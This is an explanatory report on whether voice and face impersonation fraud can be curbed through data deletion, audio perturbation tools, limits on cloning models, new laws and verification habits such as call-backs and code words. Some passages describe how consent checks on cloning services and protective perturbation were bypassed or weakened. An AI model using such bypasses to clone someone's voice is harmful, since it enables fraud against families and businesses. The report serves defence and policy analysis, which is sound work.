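The individual cases don't settle the question either. Brie DeStefano had little audio online and her mother still got a call, but one case can't show whether girls with large public accounts are at greater risk. If the caller did clone her voice, a school or sports interview provided enough audio. If the caller used an actor, her lack of social media accounts could not have prevented the call. Likewise, removing the hospital porter's wedding video would not stop a stranger from phoning his father and sobbing.

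## Can impersonation be prevented by limiting personal data?

Limiting personal data can prevent some impersonations, mainly of people with few recordings online. It can do little to protect the voice or face of anyone who often appears in public. It works better for context data, such as phone numbers, because improved models can copy a voice from a shorter clip but can't work out a number that nobody has published, sold or leaked.

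### How much would have to go

Suppose someone has 40 minutes of speech online and an impostor's model needs 20 minutes. Removing half of the speech is enough. If the model needs only five seconds, the person has to remove 2,395 of 2,400 seconds, or 99.8%. For an amount of public speech *A* and a data threshold *T*, the share to remove is

share = 1 − *T* / *A*

and no removal is necessary if *A* is already below *T*.

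| Speech online | Threshold of 20 minutes | Threshold of 1 minute | Threshold of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (the chief executive) | 99.2% | 99.96% | 99.997% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 10 seconds (the hospital porter) | None | None | 50% |
| None | None | None | None |

Someone who deletes 90% of their 40 minutes of audio therefore gains no protection, because the remaining four minutes are 48 times the five seconds the model needs. Even cutting the total to just under five seconds may not prevent cloning, since listeners in one test rated clones from two-second clips almost as highly as clones from eight-second ones.

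The number of places where the speech appears matters more than its length. If all 40 minutes are in one podcast episode, a single request might remove everything. If they are spread over many short clips, the person must succeed nearly every time. Suppose each attempt to remove a clip has a 95% chance of success (an invented figure). The chance of removing all of them is 60% for ten clips, 36% for twenty and 8% for fifty. Removal would not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

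Trying to remove the recordings is hopeless for the chief executive. The porter has only one clip to remove, but it is in a friend's wedding video, so the friend must agree. Other people also controlled Brie DeStefano's interviews about school and sports.

People with no public audio have nothing to delete, and they benefit most from keeping recordings of their voice private. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) notes that an attacker could still secretly record someone in public, or use private recordings if the two know each other. But both methods require the attacker to be near the person or know them, which rules out most fraudsters abroad.

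Photographs leave even less room, because a single good portrait is enough.

### Caution, defaults and bulk collection

People can limit their data by posting less, or only to friends, which helps most before any recording exists. Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* argues that anyone who sends occasional voice messages or speaks on an answering machine has already supplied more than enough audio to clone their voice. That is enough audio, but strangers can get a public video much more easily than a voice message on a friend's phone.

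Default settings affect many more people than advice does, because most users never change them. If new accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok were private by default, strangers would not have access to many ordinary people's recordings and lists of relatives. Platforms have a commercial reason to resist this change, since public posts reach more viewers.

Platforms can also limit bulk collection, for example by restricting how many profiles one visitor can open in an hour. This can't stop an impostor who wants one clip of one person, but it can make it expensive to search thousands of families for a promising one. In the earlier invented example, research raised the expected gain from calling the porter's father by $4, and software did the research for 20 cents. A limit that raised the cost of that research above $4 would make it unprofitable, even though the facts would still be available.

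### Erasure rights in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, which lets them require an organization to delete their personal data in certain circumstances. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so it covers recordings of someone's voice and pictures of their face as well as customer records.

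But the right has an exception for freedom of expression, so a broadcaster can usually keep an interview. The regulation doesn't apply to purely private activity, such as sending a wedding video to relatives. People also have to find each organization that holds a recording and ask it separately.

Regulators are not satisfied with how organizations respond to requests to erase personal data. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, 32 data protection authorities looked into 764 organizations in 2025, and nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The EDPB says it chose the subject because people often use this right and often complain about it.

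The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed a position on amending it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to make AI training easier but keep the existing definition of personal data, so voices and faces would still be covered (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects in its statement *AI* that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

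### California's deletion platform

California has gone further with data brokers. A state law, the Delete Act, lets a resident send one request to every registered broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened in January 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. A request works as follows:

1. The person proves that they live in California, then enters their name, phone number and email address. They can add identifiers for a phone or car.
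2. DROP turns each entry into a scrambled code, so that state employees can't read it.
3. At least every 45 days, each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes.
4. The broker deletes what it holds on the people it has matched and reports the result. JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* adds that it must keep a list of these people so that it doesn't collect or sell their data again.

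CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, about 1.4% of California's 39 million residents. About two months after processing began, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more of the over 650 registered brokers. The other brokers may have had no record of the person, had only an exempt record, or not yet finished, because they can take up to 90 days. The agency has not published figures on whether users receive fewer fraudulent calls.

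Data brokers that fail to register face a fine of $200 a day, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, or 182 days at that rate. A fine that size may not worry a large broker, but it shows that the agency pursues companies outside California.

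The platform is useful against impersonation mainly because of the kind of data brokers hold. JD Supra's list includes a person's family and friends and how often they interact, which is the information an impostor needs to connect a voice with somebody who would recognize it. However, brokers may keep publicly available information, such as public records, and companies may keep what people gave them directly. The porter's request also wouldn't delete his father's phone number from the father's own file, so the father would have to send a request too.

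DROP does very little to remove voice recordings and images of faces. A request covers "any personal information" that a broker holds on the person, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, and California's definition includes audio and images. But brokers search by name, phone number and email address, so they would miss a video without those labels. Interviews and public posts probably fall under the exemption for public information, and a video site is not normally a data broker.

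A second California law takes effect on January 1, 2027. At present, a business that receives a deletion request can keep data it obtained from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) says that the new law closes this gap, as Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have. This should reduce the data exposed in future breaches, but it can't retrieve data that earlier breaches exposed.

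### Making recordings harder to copy

Protective perturbation is a small change to a voice recording, meant to be hard to hear, that makes the recording a poor source for cloning. It lets people keep publishing recordings of their voice.

A voice-cloning model represents a speaker as a set of numbers. Protection software calculates how tiny changes to a recording would shift those numbers, then makes the changes that move them toward another person's voice. It repeats this many times while limiting how audible the changes are. People still recognize the original speaker, but a clone made from the recording should sound like somebody else. Ning Zhang, who helped develop a tool named AntiFake, told WashU that the recording "still sounds right to human listeners, but it's completely different to AI".

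The person publishing a recording can't know which model an impostor will use. In *AntiFake*, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) therefore altered recordings to disrupt several speaker encoders at once, assuming that good models describe voices in similar ways. They generated 60,000 clips with five cloning systems and kept only the convincing ones for their tests. AntiFake protected the speaker in more than 95% of those tests, even against systems not used to build it.

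*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also targets fine-tuning. Its software alters a recording until a stand-in model can learn almost nothing from it and produces something close to noise. In one test, a model fine-tuned on ordinary recordings produced speech with a similarity score of 0.604 and a word error rate of 24%. With protected recordings, the similarity score fell to 0.204 and the error rate rose to 99.6%, making the speech unintelligible to the recognizer.

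They also asked 80 people to rate the quality of clones from 0 to 5. Clones from ordinary recordings scored 4.68 and clones from protected ones 1.07. Almost all the listeners thought the protected recordings still came from the original speaker, but the listeners rated the recordings' naturalness at only 3.19, so the protection was audible. Five zero-shot models that the software had not been built against all did worse with protected recordings, but the most resistant one still scored 0.301, above the 0.25 that the researchers count as a successful clone.

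Independent tests have been less favorable. In a version of the *RVCBench* benchmark covering 18 open models, SafeSpeech disrupted most of them, but by very different amounts. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) tested AntiFake on 500 recordings with four open models and three speaker-recognition programs. At AntiFake's official setting, the programs rejected 41% to 80% of the clones, depending on the model and program. Xu was promoting a rival method and adjusted AntiFake's balance between protection and sound quality by hand, so the comparison may not show AntiFake at its best.

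Xu also varied that balance, with the following results for one model:

| Emphasis in AntiFake's settings | Clones rejected | Predicted quality of the protected recording, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound quality | 3–6% | 3.80 |
| More sound quality than protection | 47–55% | 3.32 |
| The balance Xu chose for the main test | 70–78% | 3.22 |
| Mostly protection | 91–96% | 1.57 |

A podcaster would hardly accept the sound quality in the last row, and the first row shows almost no protection. Xu's own method did better on this model, where the programs rejected 94–99% of clones at a quality of 3.80, but on another model they rejected only 43–68%. On a commercial cloning service that neither method had been adjusted for, the programs rejected 82% of clones with AntiFake and 72% with Xu's method, which sounded much better. All of these percentages come from software, so they don't show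 how many listeners would have accepted the clones.

Research such as *SceneGuard* (2025) also indicates that such protection can be weakened. A protected recording stays the same after publication while cloning models improve, so protection that works in tests against today's models may fail against later ones while the recording is still online.

Perturbation has the same limit as removing recordings, because five unprotected seconds are enough to clone a voice. It can't help the chief executive with forty hours of existing interviews, and it can't help the porter unless his friend protects the wedding video before posting it. It would be more useful if platforms applied it to every upload. This is becoming practical, since Xu's method takes one to four seconds per recording on a data-center chip, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake.

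### What can still be scarce

Kinds of personal data differ in who holds them and in whether a person can replace them after a leak.

| Data | Who has it | Can it still be scarce? | Can the person replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Both sides of each conversation | Yes, unless somebody gets into a phone or account | No, but old messages become less useful |
| Phone number | Contacts, companies, brokers | Partly | Yes, with some trouble |
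| Family links | Relatives, brokers, public records | Partly | No |
| Recordings of a child | Parents, schools, clubs | Yes, if adults don't publish them | Partly, because the voice changes with age |
| An adult's voice | Anyone who has a clip | Only for people with few recordings | No |
| An adult's face | Anyone who has a picture | Rarely | No |

Private messages are the most useful of the data that impersonators still can't easily get. They are the best source for imitating somebody's writing, and they contain facts that only the correspondents know, such as the book recommendation that exposed the Ferrari impostor. Protecting them mostly means securing phones and accounts.

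Children are the easiest people to protect this way because they start with no recordings. A clip of a boy at eight will also be a poor guide to his voice at twenty, but in the meantime someone could use it to impersonate him to his grandparents. Parents and schools make most of the decisions about children's recordings.

A voice or face is both hard to protect and poor proof of identity because, unlike a password, it can't be replaced after a breach.

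### The case for limiting data

The strongest argument for limiting personal data is that targeted fraud requires facts as well as an imitation. The fraudster needs a recipient, a phone number and a relationship to exploit, and most private people's relationships are not yet fully public. Better software makes scattered facts easier to find, but it can't find facts that aren't online. In the German phishing experiment, the researchers' software found nothing about 48% of the university's employees, so it couldn't tailor emails to them.

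Limiting data also works regardless of which model the impostor uses, including one he has already downloaded. It doesn't require AI companies to cooperate or governments to agree. It also reduces fraud that involves no AI, since a person pretending to be someone's grandson benefits from knowing the grandson's name.

Most advocates of deleting brokers' data also have other reasons for it. CalPrivacy, which sponsored the 2027 law, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that urges Californians to use DROP, want people to control who trades in their information. Brokers' files can include where people go, their income and guesses about their religious or political beliefs, according to JD Supra. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) adds children's details and, in some cases, Social Security numbers. Deleting such files hinders stalkers, identity thieves and spammers.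 These benefits may justify the effort even if deletion doesn't prevent any voice-cloning calls.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to limiting personal data is that the data is already exposed. This objection is decisive for the voices of public figures and for facts in old breaches. It is weaker for phone numbers, which change, and for new relationships, and it hardly applies to children.

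Staying silent also has drawbacks. Chief executives have to talk to investors, and voters need to hear ministers speak. If officials could demand the removal of every recording that might help an impostor, they could also erase promises and embarrassing remarks. Private people such as teachers, singers and job applicants also benefit from being heard. If they post less, they give up some of that benefit for protection that may fail because of one forgotten clip.

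Limiting personal data also won't prevent some impersonation scams, because they don't copy a specific person's voice. A caller can play the same sobbing voice to thousands of parents without a recording of any of their children.

Finally, the work of limiting data falls on potential victims, and often not on the one who loses money. The porter has to guard his voice, but his father loses the money, and neither can protect the father alone. Before DROP, people had to contact brokers one by one, and Jackson reports that 35 brokers had hidden their deletion pages from Google's search results. At five minutes each, 650 requests would take 54 hours. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a single DROP request takes under ten minutes. Private-by-default accounts would take users no time, so rules for platforms and brokers are likely to protect more people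 than advice about what to post.

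## Can impersonation be prevented by limiting the models?

Limiting the models can keep casual impostors off the most convenient cloning services, but it can't prevent impersonation, because good voice models are already free to download. A company can withhold a model, ask for proof of consent, refuse to copy certain voices or watermark the output. Most of these measures work only while the company runs the model on its own computers, and there is little evidence of how much fraud they prevent.

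### Two models that stayed private

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second clip. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. Because the technology carried new risks, OpenAI limited the model to that use and to voices it had selected. In March 2024 it described the model publicly but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The company said it was cautious because of "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (FlowingData, 2024).

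Microsoft was stricter with VALL-E 2, the 2024 successor to the model that cloned voices from three seconds of speech. It called VALL-E 2 a research project and said it had no plans to give the public access.

Each decision kept one model from fraudsters, but other companies were already selling voice cloning. Microsoft had also published a description of the first VALL-E, so researchers elsewhere could train models of the same design. About 14 months after announcing VALL-E 2, Microsoft released a speech model that anyone could download. By 2026, Clark and colleagues' open-weight model could run on a phone.

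Holding a model back can still help if others use the delay to prepare. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it urged banks to phase out voice as a way of identifying customers.

### What happened when Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice

Microsoft's VibeVoice model generates long conversations, such as podcasts, with up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025, according to the log in *VibeVoice* (2025). On September 5, the company announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code after it "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent" with its purpose. Microsoft didn't describe the misuse in the log entry.

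Users had already made copies. *VibeVoice* (2025), a version of the project that volunteers maintain, dates their backup to September 4, after Microsoft had taken the original offline. The volunteers continued development without Microsoft and later announced support for fine-tuning. The larger of the original models also remained available. One page that offers it, also titled *VibeVoice*, credits another user's re-upload as its source.

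Microsoft could delete its own pages but not the files that people had already downloaded. A license can forbid cloning people without their consent, but the company can enforce it only by finding the person who broke it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has much more control. ByteDance restricted Seedance 2.0 within three days of the demonstration with Pan Tianhong's face, and it could do so for every user.

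In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. Microsoft supplied the voices already converted into the form the model uses, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users choose one of these voices instead of supplying a voice clip, and must contact Microsoft if they want another. This restriction comes with the downloaded files, unlike a rule on a website, but it probably wouldn't stop a skilled developer.

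By mid-2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* download list showed about 649,000 downloads for the small, restricted model and 35,000 for VibeVoice-1.5B, one of the original models, which Microsoft still offered. Automated downloads inflate such counts, but the figures suggest that most developers want a fast, natural voice rather than a copy of a particular person's.

### Free models and paid services

Commercial services still produce somewhat better fakes. In Müller and Choong's game, clips from these services passed as human about ten percentage points more often than the average fake. That advantage probably matters little to an impersonator who only has to fake two frightened sentences over a poor phone line.

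An impostor can also choose from many free models, so withdrawing one would leave others available. One version of *RVCBench* covered 18 open voice models, and face-swapping programs have been free to download since about 2018.

For writing, restrictions on the best commercial models would miss some of the most convincing imitations. In *IMPersona*, a small fine-tuned model did best.

### What a consent check establishes

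A consent check can't affect a downloaded model, but it can stop a commercial service from cloning the voice of anyone whose recording a customer has. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a March 2025 assessment by the American nonprofit Consumer Reports, concluded that four of the six services took no basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. According to NBC Miami, anyone with an account on a service without safeguards can upload audio from somebody's TikTok or YouTube video.

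| What the service asked for | Services in the 2025 test | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A ticked box or similar promise that the user has the right to clone the voice | ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user made a promise |
| Only a name and an email address to open an account | Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Descript | Someone can read mail at that address |
| Audio recorded live | Resemble AI | The user didn't simply upload an old file |
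| A recorded consent statement | Descript | A voice spoke the words of the statement |

Requiring customers to tick a box may deter those who didn't know the rule, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later, but it won't stop an impostor who is willing to steal money. Thomas Claburn also lists a name and email address among the sign-up requirements, but these are no better unless the company checks that the name is real.

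Live recording is harder to satisfy, but Consumer Reports easily got past Resemble AI's version. Requiring a spoken statement is more promising because public recordings rarely contain the person saying those particular words, and the service can compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the clip. NBC Miami calls Descript's version of this safeguard "somewhat effective", while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. The companies may have changed their checks since the test.

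A good consent check has an advantage over limiting personal data because it doesn't depend on how many recordings of someone are online. An impostor would need a new statement from the person being imitated, whether a chief executive or a hospital porter, and that person wouldn't have to delete anything or even know that the service exists.

The check also excludes people who can no longer speak. In one of the pilot projects for Voice Engine, doctors in Rhode Island used a video that a young patient had recorded for a school project to restore her voice after a brain tumor took her fluent speech. A service that requires a spoken statement would turn such a patient away unless it also accepted other evidence, such as confirmation from a hospital. Having staff examine that evidence would cost more than using software to compare two recordings.

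### Blocked voices and removed speakers

A service can also refuse to copy certain people whatever the customer promises. OpenAI said it would prevent users from creating voices too similar to those of prominent figures, according to Analytics Vidhya. Software can do this by comparing each new clip with stored recordings of those people and rejecting it if its similarity score is above a cut-off.

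Such a list can't easily cover everyone, because each additional name creates another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *e*, and the list has *N* names, the chance of refusing an innocent customer is roughly

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

At the error rate of one in 200 that Saygili and colleagues measured, a list of 100 people would block about 39% of innocent customers, and a list of 1,000 would block more than 99%. To block only 1% with 1,000 names, the software would have to make no more than about one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Raising the cut-off would reduce false matches, but the software would then miss more clips of the people it was meant to protect, especially noisy clips.

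The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true, but it explains why companies begin with famous people. A list might have protected Marco Rubio or Guido Crosetto, but it would probably not have included Paolo Nastasi, the lawyer whose voice fraudsters reportedly copied in the Fideuram case, and it would certainly not include the porter. Extending the list to private people would require them to give the company recordings of their voices, creating a new collection that thieves could steal.

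The effect of removing a speaker from a model depends on how the model learned the voice. Deleting the porter's recordings from the training data would not prevent zero-shot cloning from a new clip. Deletion would help more in a case like Pan's, where the model seems to have connected his face with a voice it had learned from his videos.

Developers can train a model to produce a different voice whenever it receives a clip of someone on a list of people it must not copy. They need samples of each listed person's voice, and the training must not damage the model's ability to copy people with similar voices who have agreed to be copied. The change affects only new versions, so people who downloaded an earlier version can keep using it.

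### Watermarks and account records

A watermark is a pattern in generated audio, pictures or text that people don't notice but software can detect. It can help a platform, bank or investigator recognize a clone, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one. Metadata, the information attached to a file, can also help them recognize a clone as long as the file stays intact.

Metadata and watermarks are poorly suited to phone calls. A call carries only sound, so the metadata is lost. A watermark would have to survive the line's narrow range of frequencies, and the recipient's phone or the telephone company would have to check for it during the call. Checking a voicemail or recording afterwards might help the police, but the victim's money could already be gone.

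According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, the European Commission has found no single technique for marking AI content that meets the legal standard in Europe's new rules. Its voluntary Code of Practice therefore asks companies to combine at least two, such as signed metadata and a watermark, and to offer a detector that is normally free. The Code makes it optional to look for other traces of AI after someone has removed the marks, because existing tools aren't good enough.

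The Code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words, from watermarking. A short message in the chief executive's name asking a clerk to pay an invoice would be well under that limit.

Downloadable models are even harder to limit, because whoever runs one also controls the software around it. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the first draft of the Code suggested training such models to mark their output, with the mark encoded in their parameters. In April 2026 the human rights organization WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep this measure. Paul Weiss' summary of the final Code doesn't list it among the providers' duties.

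Account records are more useful than watermarks for finding an offender. A commercial service can record who made a clone, when they made it and how they paid, whereas someone running a downloaded model leaves no such record with its maker. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call imitating President Joe Biden that discouraged them from voting in a primary. Researchers identified ElevenLabs as the likely source of the voice, and the company suspended an account, according to press reports at the time. However, the public learned which political consultant ordered the call after the man he paid to make the recording talked to reporters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, later fined the consultant $6 million.

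This is encouraging evidence for tracing, but the call copied a president's voice and went to thousands of people. A family that loses $5,400 can't expect the same attention from researchers and regulators. Tracing also depends on the information in the account, and four of the services in the 2025 test asked only for a name and an email address.

### Whom the laws bind

Fraud is already illegal, with or without AI, so a new law changes little for a caller who impersonates the porter to his father. Its effect depends more on whether it also applies to cloning services, platforms or telephone companies.

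| Rule | Status | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | In force since February 2024 | Callers who use an AI voice without the recipient's consent |
| FTC impersonation rule | In force since April 2024 | People posing as businesses or government agencies |
| NO FAKES bill, United States | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026, with votes in both chambers still needed | People and companies that make or distribute unauthorized replicas, including platforms |
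| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | In force since August 2, 2026, with later dates for some duties | Providers of AI systems, and those who publish deepfakes made with them |
| Danish likeness bill | Introduced on October 8, 2026 | People who share imitations, and platforms that host them |

The FCC decided that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. Slator describes the decision less precisely, as making these voices illegal. The decision closed a possible loophole and gave the authorities another way to penalize mass calls. In its 2024 form, the FTC's rule would cover someone posing as a police officer in Florida, but not someone posing as a private person's grandson. When it issued that rule, the agency also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals.

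The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States, famous or not, a property right in digital copies of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026) on June 18 (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). Earlier versions failed to pass, but Manatt considers this one the most likely so far to become law, partly because it has new sponsors and stronger protections for free speech (*Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The bill would let people contest the removal of something they posted. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that platforms could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work and that the House Judiciary Committee had not yet considered its version.

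In a statement from her office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, presents it as a measure against fraud, arguing that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". But somebody has to sue to enforce a property right, and the porter would first have to discover who had phoned his father. The right would be much more useful to a singer whose voice appears in an unauthorized song, because the song stays online and a known company hosts it.

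Article 50 of the AI Act binds more of the companies that supply cloning tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains that providers must add marks to their systems' output that software can detect, while people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to anyone exposed to them. Paul Weiss says single-purpose tools such as voice cloners may be covered. Companies with generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

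These duties concern openness about AI, and Article 50 doesn't restrict what people may use AI for. A service could comply by marking every clone, even if it never asked whether the person copied had agreed. The duties also apply to AI systems rather than models, so they fall mainly on whoever builds a usable product, including a company that uses someone else's model. About 190 organizations had signed the Code by the end of July, but an impostor won't add the audible disclaimer the Code requires for audio-only deepfakes.

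Denmark's bill would require a person's permission for sharing realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, but not for making them. Its main aim is to make platforms remove such imitations quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, found that somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking. She hopes the law will take effect at the new year. An earlier draft set a start date of July 1, 2026, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

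Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire, parody and political criticism would remain legal unless they amounted to seriously dangerous misinformation. Stampe expects courts to find the boundary hard to draw. Under the draft that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described, protection would last 50 years after the person's death, and people would use the EU's existing procedures for reporting illegal content to platforms.

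The Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledged in its summary of the agreement behind the bill that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video that a platform removed there might still be visible elsewhere. Such a law could help against a fake advertisement or a public video, but no platform could remove a private phone call, which would be over by the time anyone reported it.

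Cyprus added a similar right to its copyright law in March 2026, and Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* lists fraud and impersonation among the risks that prompted it. France and Italy have made some kinds of unauthorized sharing a crime, according to the IP Helpdesk.

### Which impostors a limit would stop

One argument for limiting models is that relatively few companies run popular cloning services, while millions of people have recordings online. A requirement on those companies would protect even people who have never heard of voice cloning. It would most hinder offenders with little technical skill, who can use a website within minutes, whereas a downloaded model may require a suitable computer, installation and troubleshooting.

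How much fraud this prevents depends on what an impostor does after a service refuses. If a share *s* of impostors who clone voices use services that a rule would cover, and a share *r* of those find another way, the rule prevents

prevented share = *s* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of attackers who clone voices use services covered by the rule. If three in four of them switch to a service with weaker safeguards, a downloaded model or an accomplice, the rule prevents 20% of the attacks. If only one in four switches, it prevents 60%. Both figures count only attacks that use a clone, and a caller who gives up on cloning may still phone the same family with a sobbing actor.

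The share who switch probably grows over time. Downloadable models are becoming smaller and easier to run, and one skilled person can install a model and sell its output to many who lack the skill. Criminals who hope to take €95 million from a bank can also afford to hire someone who has it. Limits on models are therefore likely to hinder opportunists more than they hinder the people who attacked Arup or Fideuram.

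The main argument against strict limits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. Patients who have lost their voices, blind people who listen to synthetic speech and small companies that dub videos all benefit from good, cheap models. A patient who relies on a cloned voice every day may want a downloadable model, so that the voice doesn't disappear if a company closes or raises its price. A ban on open-weight voice models would take this option away, and criminals would keep the copies they already had.

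A consent check on commercial services takes most customers less than a minute, so the objection to it is much weaker. Requiring companies to verify customers' identities would make impersonators easier to trace, but the companies would have to collect passport and payment details that could leak. Customers could end up more exposed to impersonation unless the companies protect those records well.

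It is uncertain whether any restriction has reduced fraud. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice because of misuse but didn't publish the number of cases before or after. Consumer Reports tested what the services allowed, not how often criminals used them. The FBI's figure for distress scams doesn't show which service or model, if any, produced the voice.

A useful study would compare complaints about a cloning service's voices before and after it introduced a spoken consent statement, and check whether complaints about other services rose at the same time. Researchers would need to examine recordings of the calls to tell which service had made each voice. Cloning companies already have some of the necessary data in their abuse reports and account records.

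## What stops an impersonation once the data and the model are available?

Even an impostor with a perfect clone can be stopped by a check that relies on something they don't control, such as the real person's phone. Few studies have measured how much fraud such checks prevent, and much of the support for them is advice from police, banks and experts. The best evidence comes from the UK, where the value of scams that trick people into sending money fell by about a fifth after banks were required to refund victims.

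Recipients can't rely on hearing whether a caller is an AI. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026) that up to 36% of American adults would or might do what a supposed relative in distress asked. Each of the 4,100 participants judged one recording or transcript of a scam, so none heard an imitation of their own relative, and saying what one would do is easier than sending money. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants were so suspicious that they recognized human callers as human less than half the time. The researchers therefore recommend teaching people to notice manipulation instead of AI voices.

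### Reaching the real person

In a call-back, the recipient hangs up and phones the person on a number they already had. This cuts off the impostor, because the new call goes to the real person however good the voice on the first call was. It works equally well if the first caller was a sobbing human actor rather than an AI-generated voice.

Phoning the real person to check fails if the recipient of the call is too frightened to hang up. Arshad reports that Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal in California ended when she phoned her daughter, but by then she had lost money she doesn't expect to get back. The caller had ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her.

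Phoning a relative to check a suspicious call also fails if nobody answers. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), 37 residents of an independent living facility, aged 70 to 94, discussed how they deal with scam calls. Many already phoned relatives to confirm suspicious messages, but some pointed out that this wouldn't help if they couldn't get through immediately. The hospital porter's father would also expect no answer if his son really were under arrest. One resident's partial solution was to ask the caller who else in the family knew and then phone that person.

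Some of the residents ignored unknown callers altogether, on their families' advice, and missed urgent medical messages as a result.

A call-back can also reach an impostor who has taken over the person's phone number or messaging account. Calling is therefore safer than replying in the chat where the request arrived.

### Secrets and personal questions

A code word protects against an impostor who has context data, because no post, data broker or company database contains it. The FBI and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau recommend that families agree on one, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). This is advice, not a measured result. People forget code words, strangers can overhear them, and a trusted friend might give them away. A father who hears his son sobbing may not think to ask for the word, or may accept that his son is too upset to remember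 it.

*Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* also describes a blogger's proposal to replace the code word with the kind of six-digit code people use to sign in to websites. Each family member scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, and their phones then show the same code, which changes every 30 seconds. During a call, each side reads out half of it. An impersonator guessing three digits would be right once in 1,000 tries, and nobody has to remember anything. However, every relative has to install the app, and a thief with one unlocked phone would have the family's codes.

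Asking a caller a personal question requires no preparation. One of the residents in the study by LaRubbio and colleagues told a caller who claimed to be her grandson that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. An impostor who had researched the family could have answered, so questions about names, schools and pets become weaker as context data spreads. The question that exposed the Ferrari caller was better because its answer wasn't public.

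As LaRubbio and colleagues point out, both kinds of check also depend on the recipient first finding the call suspicious. A company can avoid this by requiring a check on every large payment, so that an employee can call the chief executive back without questioning her honesty.

### A second approver and a delay

U.S. Bank's *BEC and deepfake fraud* advises companies to arrange payments so that nobody can request, approve and send a transfer alone. An impostor then needs two people, rather than one, to act without checking. This too is advice, given without evidence of how much fraud it prevents.

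A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same false source, as the chairman and the head of finance did at Fideuram. The second approver has to contact the supposed requester separately and be able to refuse a superior.

A payment delay gives the target time to calm down and others time to notice the fraud. At Fideuram, delaying each transfer by a day might have left more of the money to save when the Portuguese bank gave its warning. But the employee at Arup took about a week to check with the head office, so a short delay might not have helped. An impostor who stays in touch can also keep deceiving the target during the delay.

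Delays also inconvenience people making legitimate urgent payments, so banks have reason to use delays selectively. UK banks offer a name check, Confirmation of Payee, which tells customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. A fraudster has to explain away any mismatch, for example by saying that the account belongs to a lawyer.
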